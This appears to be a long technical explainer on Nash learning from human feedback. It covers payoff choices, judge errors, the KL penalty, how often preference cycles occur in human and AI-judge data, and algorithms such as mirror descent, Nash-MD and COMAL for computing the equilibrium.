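Condorcet consistency requires only that $\Psi$ give a defeat a lower payoff than a draw, and a victory at least the payoff of a draw. $\Psi$ doesn't have to increase with the size of the majority. The earlier proof still works, because "always W" never gets a lower payoff than a draw, and every other policy gets a lower payoff than a draw against it.

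The condition for mixing requires a victory to add at least as much as the corresponding defeat takes away. The payoff $\min(t, \tfrac12)$ violates this condition because defeats lower it but victories don't raise it. Suppose that A, B and C form a cycle with majorities of 65%, and that D loses to each of them by 52% to 48%. An even mixture of A, B and C earns only $(0.5 + 0.5 + 0.35)/3 = 0.45$ against any one of the three. Always choosing D earns 0.48, and no policy can guarantee more. The equilibrium is therefore to always choose D, even though it loses to every alternative, because its losses are narrow.

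If victories add more than defeats take away, the policy still mixes but can include responses from outside the Smith set. Suppose that $\Psi(t)$ equals $t$ up to one half and $3t - 1$ above it, so a majority's lead counts three times as much as a deficit. Let A, B and C form one cycle and D, E and F another, both with majorities of 65%, and let each of A, B and C beat each of D, E and F by 52% to 48%. The first player then gives D, E or F a quarter of the time. It gains on average when both players choose from the same cycle, so the second player mostly chooses D, E and F to avoid the group that the first player uses most, and the first player must sometimes choose them too.

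Smith consistency requires victories and defeats to balance exactly, which puts the two players in the same position again. The log-odds, $\Psi(t) = \log\frac{t}{1-t}$, are one payoff that meets this condition. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds equal the difference between two rewards, and the game reduces to maximising reward without a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues therefore present the game with this payoff as a generalisation of RLHF that also handles cyclic preferences.

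Equilibria under different payoffs can include the same responses but with different probabilities. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, the log-odds payoff changes the usual probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40% to about 40.3%, 19.3% and 40.3%. A payoff that depends only on which response the majority prefers gives each a probability of one third. This payoff is discontinuous at one half, so the conditions for continuous payoffs don't apply to it, but Shi and colleagues prove separately that it is Smith consistent and that its equilibrium is mixed whenever there is no winner. They also prove that no smooth $\Psi$ can make the equilibrium reproduce a chosen set of probabilities in general.

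### When the judge is wrong

Shi and colleagues apply these results to the errors of a preference model. Suppose the model's scores get the size of majorities wrong but always put the response the majority prefers in each pair ahead. Suppose also that identical responses score one half and that the scores for the two orders of each pair sum to one. The model then has the same Condorcet winner and the same Smith set as the population. Training to its equilibrium without a KL penalty therefore gives the true winner when there is one, and otherwise a mix of responses from the true Smith set. The errors can differ from pair to pair, because the proofs rely only on which response wins each comparison and on the scores summing to one.

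However, the proportions in the mixture can be wrong, and then the policy loses its guarantee. Suppose the model predicts that 90% of the population prefer A to B, when the true figure is 70%, and its predictions for the other two pairs are correct. Its equilibrium policy outputs A, B and C about 29%, 14% and 57% of the time. Under the population's true preferences, always outputting B beats this policy 55.7% of the time.

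If a preference model's scores don't sum to one, a policy trained on it may give responses outside the Smith set. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use have this problem, including the one that Munos and colleagues describe. The policy will still find a Condorcet winner if the model scores every winning response at one half or more and every losing response below one half.

A small error can also reverse a close majority, making the equilibrium random when the population's true preferences would give a deterministic one. Suppose that 51% of people prefer X to Y, 70% prefer X to Z and 70% prefer Z to Y. X is the Condorcet winner. If the model estimates the first figure at 49%, its estimated preferences form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives X and Y about 49% each and Z about 2%. About half of users then get Y, even though most people prefer either of the other responses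 to it. This matters little in the game, because X and Y nearly tie and the policy's true worst-case win rate is still 49%, but it matters much more to a user who expects a consistent answer.

### What the KL penalty adds

Liu and colleagues' theorem applies in the limit where the KL penalty disappears. With any positive penalty weight $\tau$, the equilibrium policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy can produce, whether or not there is a Condorcet winner.

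Take two responses, where 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference policy gives each half the time. Let $p$ be the probability of A at the regularised equilibrium. Against this policy, A wins with probability $0.5p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.1p$ and B wins with probability $0.4p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5 - 0.1p$. The difference is 0.1 whatever the value of $p$, so the equilibrium formula from the previous section gives

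$$\frac{p}{1-p} = e^{0.1/\tau}.$$

At $\tau = 0.1$ the odds are $e$ to one, and A has a probability of about 73%. At $\tau = 0.01$ the odds are $e^{10}$ to one, or about 22,000 to one, and A has a probability of about 99.995%.

RLHF also gives B some probability. A correctly fitted Bradley-Terry reward is higher for A than for B by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.405, so the odds of A over B under RLHF are $1.5^{1/\tau}$ to one.

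| Penalty weight $\tau$ | Probability of A under NLHF | Probability of A under RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | almost exactly 100% |

At each of these weights, the NLHF policy is more random than the RLHF policy, although A is a clear winner and both methods favour it. Near an even split, the log-odds used by RLHF grow about four times as fast as the win probability used by NLHF, so NLHF with a weight of 0.1 behaves much like RLHF with a weight of 0.4, which gives A 73.4% of the time. Comparing how varied the two methods' answers are can therefore be misleading if both use the same $\tau$.

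The penalty adds randomness even when people agree. If everyone preferred A, a weight of 0.1 would still leave B with 0.7% under NLHF. B's share also depends on the reference policy, as in the three-response example. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that RLHF's penalty holds the model at a midpoint between the top-scoring response and an unaligned pretrained model. The same objection applies to NLHF with a penalty.

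The contrast between deterministic RLHF and random NLHF therefore holds only as $\tau$ approaches zero, and only for prompts without a Condorcet winner. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, RLHF then almost always outputs A, while NLHF still mixes all three responses. Real training runs may not get close to either limit. Liu and colleagues note that developers usually stop training before it converges, so RLHF models only partly collapse onto one response.

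RLHF can also involve a random choice that users never notice. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe three people whose rankings form a symmetric cycle, so all three responses should get the same reward. Chance events in training will probably put one slightly ahead, and a model trained by RLHF without a penalty then gives that response every time. A second training run might settle on a different response, but users of either model would see a consistent answer.

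### What the operator adds

The sampling temperature changes the mixture again after training. If A and B are single tokens, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between them. The policy that gave A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 then gives it 88% of the time, while at a temperature of 2 it gives A 62% of the time. With an even reference policy, lowering the temperature has the same effect here as lowering $\tau$, so an operator could make the NLHF policy trained at a weight of 0.1 give A 99.995% of the time by sampling at a temperature of 0.1.

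Lowering the temperature does not weaken the guarantee in this case, because it moves the policy towards a clear winner. When there is no clear winner, any change of temperature can move the policy away from the equilibrium. Suppose A, B and C are single tokens with equilibrium probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 44%, 11% and 44%, and "always C" beats the resulting policy 52.2% of the time. At a temperature of 2, they become 37%, 26% and 37%, and "always A" beats the resulting policy 51.5% of the time. Greedy decoding removes the mixture altogether.

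A user who gets two different answers to the same question can't tell which of these causes produced the difference. A developer can investigate by collecting the model's most frequent answers and having the judge compare them in pairs. If one answer beats all the others, an unregularised equilibrium restricted to those answers would give only that one, so the variation must come from the penalty, unfinished training or the sampling settings. If no answer beats all the others, some of the variation would remain however small the developer made $\tau$, unless an answer outside the sample beats them all.

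## How often do real preferences lack a majority winner?

How often real preferences lack a Condorcet winner depends mainly on how many good responses compete for first place. If people ranked a long list of responses at random, there would almost never be a Condorcet winner. But people agree that many responses are bad, and many of their remaining disagreements still leave a Condorcet winner. Most of the measured cycles described below come from AI judges and may reflect the judges' mistakes rather than a conflict between people.

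### If everyone ranked at random

Suppose each of $m$ labellers ranks $n$ responses independently and every order is equally likely. Liu and colleagues show that a Condorcet winner then exists with probability of order

$$n^{\,1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\lceil m/2\rceil$ is half of $m$, rounded up. That is $n^{-1/2}$ for three labellers, $n^{-2/3}$ for five and close to $n^{-1}$ for a large panel. Lisa Sauermann had already proved the rate for odd numbers of labellers in 2022.

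A rough calculation explains the exponent. With three labellers, a response loses to any rival that two of them rank above it. If each labeller ranks $k$ of the $n$ responses above it, any two labellers have about $k^2/n$ of those in common. To be unbeaten, the response therefore needs to be in roughly the first $\sqrt{n}$ places on all three lists. The chance of that is about $n^{-1/2}$ for each list and $n^{-3/2}$ for all three. Summing over all $n$ responses gives a chance of about $n^{-1/2}$ that one of them is unbeaten.

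Three labellers have a Condorcet winner 94% of the time when they compare three responses, about 68% with ten, 26% with 100 and 9% with 1,000.

As the number of responses $n$ grows, cycles become common faster than Condorcet winners disappear. Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of at least one cycle is at least $1 - c_1e^{-c_2 n}$ for positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$, so it approaches one exponentially. This includes cycles among responses that lose to every response outside the cycle. The equilibrium randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner, so the frequency of cycles overstates how often it randomises.

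### When some answers are better than others

In the first version of their paper, Liu and colleagues defended the assumption of random rankings as reasonable for language models, because opinions on subjective questions can be almost evenly spread. In the current version they accept that the assumption can be unrealistic, and they extend the result to the Luce model, in which each response has a weight $\lambda$. A person picks a favourite with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. The rate stays the same if all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits.

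Those limits do not allow for responses that nearly everyone considers bad. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, one person in eleven still prefers the worst response to the best. If everyone instead ranked 97 of 100 responses below the other three, and ranked those three at random, three labellers would have no majority winner 5.6% of the time, compared with 74% if they ranked all 100 at random.

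The size of the panel matters as well. In the Luce model, the share of the whole population that prefers $y$ to $y'$ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\lambda_y}{\lambda_y+\lambda_{y'}},$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with reward $\log\lambda$. The population therefore has no cycles, and if one response has the largest weight, it is the Condorcet winner. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small panel is an unreliable sample. Suppose one response has 1.65 times the weight of every rival, the largest advantage in Liu and colleagues' simulations. About 62% of the population prefers it to any given rival, yet with 100 responses it beats all the others on a panel of three only about 1% of the time.

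The theorem doesn't show that the NLHF equilibrium usually randomises, because the preference function in NLHF describes the whole population. Even if rankings are uniformly random, the population splits evenly on every pair, so every policy is an equilibrium, including the deterministic ones. The theorem is more useful as a warning about small panels, since a preference model that exactly reproduced three annotators' votes could contain many cycles that the population lacks.

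A cycle in the whole population needs groups with opposed rankings, as in the example of 40%, 30% and 30%. Liu and colleagues also simulated whole populations by drawing the shares of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. Real disagreements are more structured than these random draws. In 1948 Duncan Black showed that cycles cannot occur when the options lie along one scale and everyone prefers options closer to their own ideal. The median person's favourite then wins every vote. Disagreements about how long or how cautious an answer should be may often take this form.

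Cycles occur in large populations. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard, who found a cycle in Danish voters' preferences for prime minister. With language models, though, a cycle may also involve several wordings of the same answer, and a policy that mixes these wordings varies only its phrasing.

### Inconsistent people and inconsistent groups

Researchers often cite evidence about individuals alongside evidence about groups. For example, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites both Amos Tversky's experiments on individuals and William Gehrlein's work on voting to support the claim that human preferences are often cyclic.

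In 1969 Tversky offered people pairs of gambles from a list in which each gamble had a slightly smaller prize than the one before and a slightly better chance of winning it. Some participants chose the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours on the list, since the chances looked much the same, but chose the better chance when the gambles came from opposite ends, so their choices formed a cycle. Someone might judge responses similarly, choosing the clearer of two almost equally accurate answers but the more accurate one when the gap in accuracy is large.

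Later psychologists disputed how common this is. In 2011, Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most of the evidence fits people whose rankings are consistent at any moment but change between occasions. If so, a cycle in one person's repeated choices can arise in the same way as a cycle in a group.

Pairwise votes can sometimes reveal that individuals are inconsistent. A person with a consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". For any group of consistent people, it follows that

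$$P(A \succ B) + P(B \succ C) + P(C \succ A) \le 2.$$

In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, the three majorities add up to exactly this limit (0.7 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2). If all three majorities were 80%, the sum would exceed the limit, so at least some people would have to be inconsistent or careless. The equilibrium would be an even mixture, as in any cycle with three equal majorities, but it would not be a compromise between groups with different settled views.

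### Cycles made by AI judges

Three studies measured how often an AI judge's verdicts form a cycle when it compares three responses to the same prompt. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models by having a judge pick the better response. They took responses from four sets of three models, showed each pair to the judge in both orders and averaged the results. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, tested judges on questions that need detailed, multi-sentence answers. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, used UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several model responses per prompt.

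| Judge | Study | Share of cases with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 4.0% to 8.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Xu and colleagues | 20.9% to 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | Jahan and colleagues | 4.7% |
| Llama-4 | Jahan and colleagues | 12.2% |
| Gemini-2.5 | Jahan and colleagues | 15.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | Tripathi and colleagues | 7.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | Tripathi and colleagues | 10.8% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each comparison would produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of verdicts are cycles. GPT-3.5-Turbo comes close to that rate. Xu and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish better responses from worse ones, so its verdicts reflected biases, such as favouring a response because of its position in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo produced the most cycles when all three models were about equally good. Position bias explains some but not all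 of the cycles in the study.

The three sets of rates are not directly comparable because the prompts, responses and procedures differ. Jahan and colleagues also do not report how many triples they used to calculate their rates. All of these judges are more than a year old, so the rates may not hold for newer judges.

Tripathi and colleagues found that judges rarely declare ties when they compare responses directly, which could produce such cycles. They gave four judges pairs of responses that followed instructions equally well but differed in style. When the judges scored each response separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but when they compared the two directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. A judge that picks a winner between equal responses may decide one pair on how confident they sound and the next on length. In another test, rewriting the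 losing response in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style reversed about 35% of direct comparisons, compared with 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores.

A policy trained on such a judge would mix its responses even where people agree. Averaging over prompts can hide cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models across the whole benchmark and found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's overall win rates, although some individual prompts had them. NLHF's equilibrium depends on the preferences for each prompt, so a leaderboard without cycles is only weak evidence about whether that equilibrium randomises.

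### Several orderings in one model

In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) suggest another explanation for these inconsistencies, that a model's choices can combine several consistent rankings, much as a group's votes do. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 items in each of four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city is larger and which isotope has the longer half-life. Each model saw every pair many times, in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

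The study first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could produce the results. Any such model obeys strong stochastic transitivity: if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time. In nearly all cases, the violations were larger than a single noisy ranking could explain, and significant violations remained when the wording and order were fixed. But the rule can be violated without a cycle. If A beat C only 65% of the time, the rule would fail, but A would still be the Condorcet winner. The study therefore doesn't measure how often a majority winner is missing.

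Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, with some purely random choices added. The mixture generally predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking, and often better. But mixtures also appeared on factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. This is confusion about a fact, and a policy that randomised because of it would give wrong answers without representing anybody's values. Chawla and colleagues add that correlated errors could look like several rankings, and that they have not independently checked the rankings they inferred.

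They also applied the method to human choices in the car dilemma and found three rankings. The largest, with 59% of the weight, favours saving children and pregnant women, and the second, with 26%, favours saving high-status people such as doctors and executives. This disagreement need not produce a cycle, because if 59% of people shared one exact ranking, they would decide every pairwise vote and their first choice would be the Condorcet winner.

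*ELSPR* (2025) instead treats cycles as errors in the data used to train AI judges, and proposes a way to remove them. This makes sense for questions with a factual answer, such as the size of a city. But when the cycles reflect real disagreement between people, removing them could produce a judge that always picks a winner even though the population is divided.

### Preference models that can represent a cycle

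A preference model that reads both responses together can give any probability for each pair, so it can represent cycles. But it must run separately for every pair, which is slow when there are many responses. Huang and colleagues describe an alternative by Zhang and others, the General Preference Model, that needs less computation. It gives each response a vector and computes the odds that one response beats another from their two vectors. In the simplest version, the vectors are points on a circle and each response beats those within half a turn clockwise, so three evenly spaced responses form a cycle.

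This version cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. Such a response would need the whole cycle to lie within half a turn of it, but points within half a turn have a single order and can't form a cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that more dimensions help, although no fixed number is enough for every possible cycle. They therefore add an ordinary reward $r$ to the vectors $v$:

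$$\log\frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)} = r(y) - r(y') + v_y^{\top} W v_{y'}.$$

The matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when the two responses are swapped. With a large enough reward, one response can beat all the others, even if there are cycles among them. In NLHF, whether such a winner exists determines whether the equilibrium is deterministic, so a model that fails to capture the winner could make the policy randomise unnecessarily.

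Huang and colleagues tested the combined model on synthetic data built from UltraFeedback to contain both rankings and cycles. It learned faster and more accurately than the General Preference Model. This shows that the model can recover cycles from data that contain them, but not how common cycles are in human preferences. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combined model improved on both Bradley-Terry and the General Preference Model, by 1.23% with a small Gemma model. That gain could come from the model's extra flexibility, so it isn't evidence of cycles in human preferences either.

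### What the datasets can show

Many preference datasets have two responses per prompt and one label per pair. A cycle needs at least three responses, so these datasets cannot contain one. A preference model trained on them can still predict cycles for new sets of responses, but researchers cannot use the data to check those predictions directly.

Adding a third response is not enough to reliably detect a cycle if each pair gets one label from a different person. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, the three labels would form a cycle 33% of the time. They would also form a cycle 22% of the time in a population without one, where 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 70% prefer A to C. A cycle among single labels is therefore weak evidence of a cycle in the population.

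Some collection methods rule out cycles. Most of LFQA-HP-1M's 1.3 million comparisons come from online discussions, where a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one. Scores put the comments in a single order, so these labels can't form a cycle, however much the readers disagreed. The same is true when one labeller ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's labellers did for its early RLHF models.

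Researchers need several annotators to compare the same three or more responses to find a cycle produced by consistent people. The human judgments in MT-Bench, a set of 80 test questions, come closer to this design. According to Tripathi and colleagues, each question has responses from six models, and people made 1,689 judgments of the first turn. Six responses make 15 pairs per question, so the average pair has only about 1.4 judgments. If 60% of people prefer one response to another, most members of a five-person panel will prefer the other response about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 101.

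## How can the equilibrium be computed?

Linear programming can find the equilibrium exactly when there are only a few possible responses. A language model has far too many for this, so developers start from an existing policy and improve it in small steps. With the simplest methods, the policy can circle the equilibrium forever on prompts without a Condorcet winner, even though the average of all past policies approaches it. Newer methods make the latest policy converge as well. But most of their guarantees assume that the developer knows every win rate exactly and can set each response's probability separately, and neither is true of a language model.

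### Solving a short list exactly

Linear programming finds the largest value of a quantity subject to constraints that are weighted sums of the unknowns. Here the unknowns are the response probabilities and the worst-case win rate $v$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,v}\; v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_y \pi(y)\,P(y \succ y') \ge v \;\text{ for every } y', \qquad \sum_y \pi(y) = 1, \qquad \pi(y) \ge 0.$$

Each response $y'$ contributes one constraint, which requires the policy to win at least $v$ of the time against an opponent that always gives $y'$. In the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, the constraints are

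$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.6c \ge v\\
\text{against B:}\quad & 0.7a + 0.5b + 0.3c \ge v\\
\text{against C:}\quad & 0.4a + 0.7b + 0.5c \ge v
\end{aligned}
$$

and the solution is the familiar mixture of 40%, 20% and 40%, with $v = 0.5$.

The computation is manageable with 1,000 responses, which give 1,000 constraints and 499,500 pairs to compare. But there are $10^{500}$ possible responses of exactly 100 tokens, so there would be too many unknowns to write down.

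A developer could instead sample 20 responses to one prompt, have the judge compare all 190 pairs and solve that small game. The solution is a lottery over those 20 responses, and it might lose to a response outside the sample. It also applies only to that prompt, so the developer has to train the network itself to get a model that can respond to new prompts.

### Measuring the distance left

Training needs a measure of progress. Exploitability is the amount by which a policy's worst-case win rate falls short of one half:

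$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac12 - \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Exploitability is zero at an equilibrium and positive for any other policy. In the example, "always A" has an exploitability of 0.1 and an even mixture has 0.033. Many papers report the duality gap instead. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* that, for one prompt, this gap equals twice the largest lead any response has over the policy, so it is twice the exploitability.

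In the regularised game, the payoff $J$ replaces the win rate in the formula. A policy can have zero exploitability in that game but not in the original one, so it matters which version a paper reports.

Proofs often track the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy, because it is easier to follow from one step to the next than exploitability. A policy at divergence $d$ from an equilibrium of the original game has an exploitability of at most $\sqrt{d/2}$, so a small divergence implies low exploitability.

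No one can compute the exploitability of a real language model. Training a rival against it gives only a lower bound.

### Why the current policy can go in circles

Fictitious play, which dates from 1951, is the oldest of these methods. In every round, the player chooses the best reply to the average of all past policies. If the player starts with "always A" in the example and breaks ties alphabetically, the first five rounds give A, C, C, B and B, and the next six all give A. After 100 rounds, the average policy gives A 38% of the time, B 20% and C 42%, and its exploitability is only 0.008.

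The policy in round 100, however, is "always B", with an exploitability of 0.2. Every round's policy is deterministic, so none can have an exploitability below 0.1. The runs of identical choices also get longer, with the player choosing C in every round from 77 to 95.

Online mirror descent makes smaller changes. It multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with the response's win rate against the current policy:

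$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)}.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Smaller steps do not cure the problem, as a short calculation shows. For any equilibrium policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{t+1}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_t) = \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t)} \;-\; \eta\,P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t).$$

If $\pi^*$ gives every response some probability, as in the example, it wins exactly half the time against any policy, so the last term is $\eta/2$. The first term is at least $\eta/2$, because the current policy wins half the time against itself and the average of an exponential is never below the exponential of the average. The divergence therefore grows at every step unless the policy is an equilibrium. Starting from equal probabilities with $\eta = 1$, the first step increases the divergence from 0.0437 to 0.0441, and the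 policy slowly spirals outwards.

This happens only when the equilibrium is mixed. If there is a Condorcet winner, it beats the current policy more than half the time, so the last term is larger than $\eta/2$. With a small enough learning rate, mirror descent then converges to the winner.

### Why the average converges, and what it costs

The average policy does better because of a quantity called regret. A player's regret after $T$ rounds is the number of extra wins it could have expected from giving the single best response every time, against the same opponents. A policy that plays itself wins exactly half the time, so the average regret per round is

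$$\max_y \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12 \;=\; \max_y P(y \succ \bar\pi) - \tfrac12,$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average of the $T$ policies. The right-hand side is the exploitability of $\bar\pi$. Any method whose average regret goes to zero therefore has an average policy that approaches equilibrium, even if the current policy never settles down.

If mirror descent starts from equal probabilities on $n$ responses and uses a well-chosen learning rate, the standard bound on this exploitability after $T$ updates is $\sqrt{\log n/(2T)}$. Reducing it to 0.01 takes at most about 5,500 updates for three responses and 5.8 million for $10^{500}$. The required number of updates grows slowly with the number of responses because the bound depends only on the logarithm of $n$.

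However, the average is a mixture of $T$ different models, and the operator has to keep all of them available. A model with 7 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes, so 1,000 saved copies would take up 14 terabytes. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) point out in *COMAL* that averaging the outputs of many language models means serving them all at once, and they know of no one who has done it.

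Averaging the weights gives a different policy, and Munos and colleagues describe the weight average in their Nash-EMA method as an approximation. Researchers have therefore looked for last-iterate convergence, where the latest policy approaches the equilibrium and the developer can discard the earlier ones.

### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues' main method, Nash-MD, aims at the unique regularised equilibrium. Each update has two parts. The first forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy:

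$$\pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y)^{\,1-\eta\tau}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,\eta\tau}.$$

This takes a weighted average of log-probabilities instead of probabilities. With $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the current policy has a weight of 90% and the reference policy has 10%. The second part uses the mixture both as the starting point and as the opponent:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \;\propto\; \pi_t^{\text{mix}}(y)\,e^{\eta P(y \succ \pi_t^{\text{mix}})}.$$

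The table shows one update for the population of 40%, 30% and 30%, with $\eta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$. The current and reference policies both start as even mixtures, so their geometric mixture is also even.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the mixture | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Win rate against the mixture | 53.3% | 50.0% | 46.7% |
| Multiplier, $e^{\text{win rate}}$ | 1.705 | 1.649 | 1.595 |
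| New probability | 34.5% | 33.3% | 32.2% |

C loses probability, although the unregularised equilibrium gives it 40%. C does badly against an even mixture because B beats C by more than C beats A. C would do better against a policy that gave A more often.

With this penalty, though, C never recovers to 40%, because its probability at the regularised equilibrium is only 30.6%. The update moves towards that equilibrium, reducing exploitability in the regularised game from 0.0037 to 0.0031, but exploitability in the original game rises slightly, from 0.033 to 0.034.

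Repeating the update with the same settings leads to about 43.3%, 26.7% and 30.0%. This differs slightly from the regularised equilibrium of 42.7%, 26.7% and 30.6% because the opponent is the mixture, not the policy itself. The difference disappears as the learning rate shrinks.

### The bound for Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues prove that each update satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; (1-\eta_t\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + 2\eta_t^2,$$

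where $\pi^*_\tau$ is the regularised equilibrium and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at step $t$. The pull towards the reference policy removes a fraction $\eta_t\tau$ of the remaining divergence, while the step itself adds an error of at most $2\eta_t^2$. If the learning rate stays constant, the guarantee levels off at $2\eta/\tau$. They therefore let it shrink as $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, which gives

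$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_T) \;\le\; \frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

The proof is by induction. Substituting the learning rate turns the first inequality into

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_{t+1}) \;\le\; \frac{t}{t+2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*_\tau\|\pi_t) + \frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)^2}.$$

At $t = 0$ the first term vanishes, so the bound holds after one update wherever training started. If it holds at step $t$, the right-hand side is at most

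$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)}\left(\frac{t}{t+1} + \frac{1}{t+2}\right),$$

and the bracket is less than one, so the bound holds at step $t+1$ as well.

At $\tau = 0.1$ the bound is $800/(T+1)$, so it takes about 80,000 updates to guarantee a divergence of at most 0.01. At $\tau = 0.01$ it takes about 8 million. The bound doesn't depend on the number of responses or on how small their reference probabilities are. Munos and colleagues contrast this with a related method by Shani and others, whose speed depends on the smallest non-zero reference probability. That probability is extremely small for a language model.

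The proof assumes a table of probabilities and exact win rates against the mixture. With a network, the developer draws a response $y$ from the current policy and $y'$ from the mixture, asks the judge to compare them, and changes the weights in the direction

$$\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\left(P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right).$$

This makes $y$ more likely if its lead over $y'$ outweighs the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Sampling from the mixture is awkward because normalising it exactly requires a sum over every possible response. A program can instead mix the two models' next-token probabilities, but this produces a different distribution over whole responses.

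### Is the mixture necessary?

Mirror descent can also be applied to the regularised game. Written with log-probabilities, its update and the one in Nash-MD have the same form:

$$\log \pi_{t+1}(y) = (1-\eta\tau)\log\pi_t(y) + \eta\tau\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + \eta\,P(y \succ \text{opponent}) + \text{constant}.$$

Mirror descent uses the current policy as the opponent, while Nash-MD uses the geometric mixture. Munos and colleagues chose the mixture partly because methods like mirror descent may oscillate.

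Liu and colleagues' COMAL paper shows that the KL penalty is enough to stop the oscillation. If the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $\tau/(\tau^2 + 0.5)$, each mirror-descent update multiplies the bound on the divergence by the constant factor $1 - \eta\tau/2$, which is called linear convergence. At the largest allowed learning rate, cutting the divergence by a factor of 1,000 takes at most about 700 updates for $\tau = 0.1$ and 69,000 for $\tau = 0.01$.

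*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* lists mirror descent as converging only on average, but in its simulations mirror descent did about as well as the paper's new method at larger penalties. This is consistent with the more favourable result that the last iterate also converges. The mixture in Nash-MD is therefore one way to get last-iterate convergence, and a small enough learning rate is another.

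### Moving the reference policy

All these guarantees are for the regularised equilibrium, not the original one. Two methods from 2024 remove this limitation by solving a series of regularised games. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) calls the reference policy a magnet because the penalty pulls the current policy towards it. The method finds the regularised equilibrium, makes that policy the new magnet and repeats. COMAL does the same and can use any existing solver for the inner games.

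With exact solutions and $\tau = 0.1$, the example goes as follows.

| Games solved | A | B | C | Divergence from the original equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.044 |
| 1 | 42.7% | 26.7% | 30.6% | 0.023 |
| 2 | 46.8% | 20.4% | 32.8% | 0.013 |
| 3 | 45.8% | 17.2% | 37.0% | 0.007 |

The probabilities overshoot, with A rising well above 40% and B dropping below 20%, but the divergence keeps falling. The penalty weight never has to shrink, because each game's solution becomes the reference for the next.

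Both papers prove that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but neither proof gives the number of games this takes. Within each game, magnetic preference optimisation converges linearly.

The COMAL theorem also requires an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. The example satisfies this condition, but real prompts almost never will. An equilibrium gives no probability to responses outside the Smith set, and a language model can produce plenty of text that nearly everyone would reject. Wang and colleagues state their theorem without this condition and extend it to games solved only approximately.

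### Looking ahead

EGPO uses an older idea from optimisation, the extragradient method. It first updates the current policy using win rates against that same policy, which produces a trial policy. It then returns to the current policy and makes the real update from there, using win rates against the trial policy, which is the opponent in the shared formula above. Using an estimate of the opponent's next policy instead of its current one counteracts the circling.

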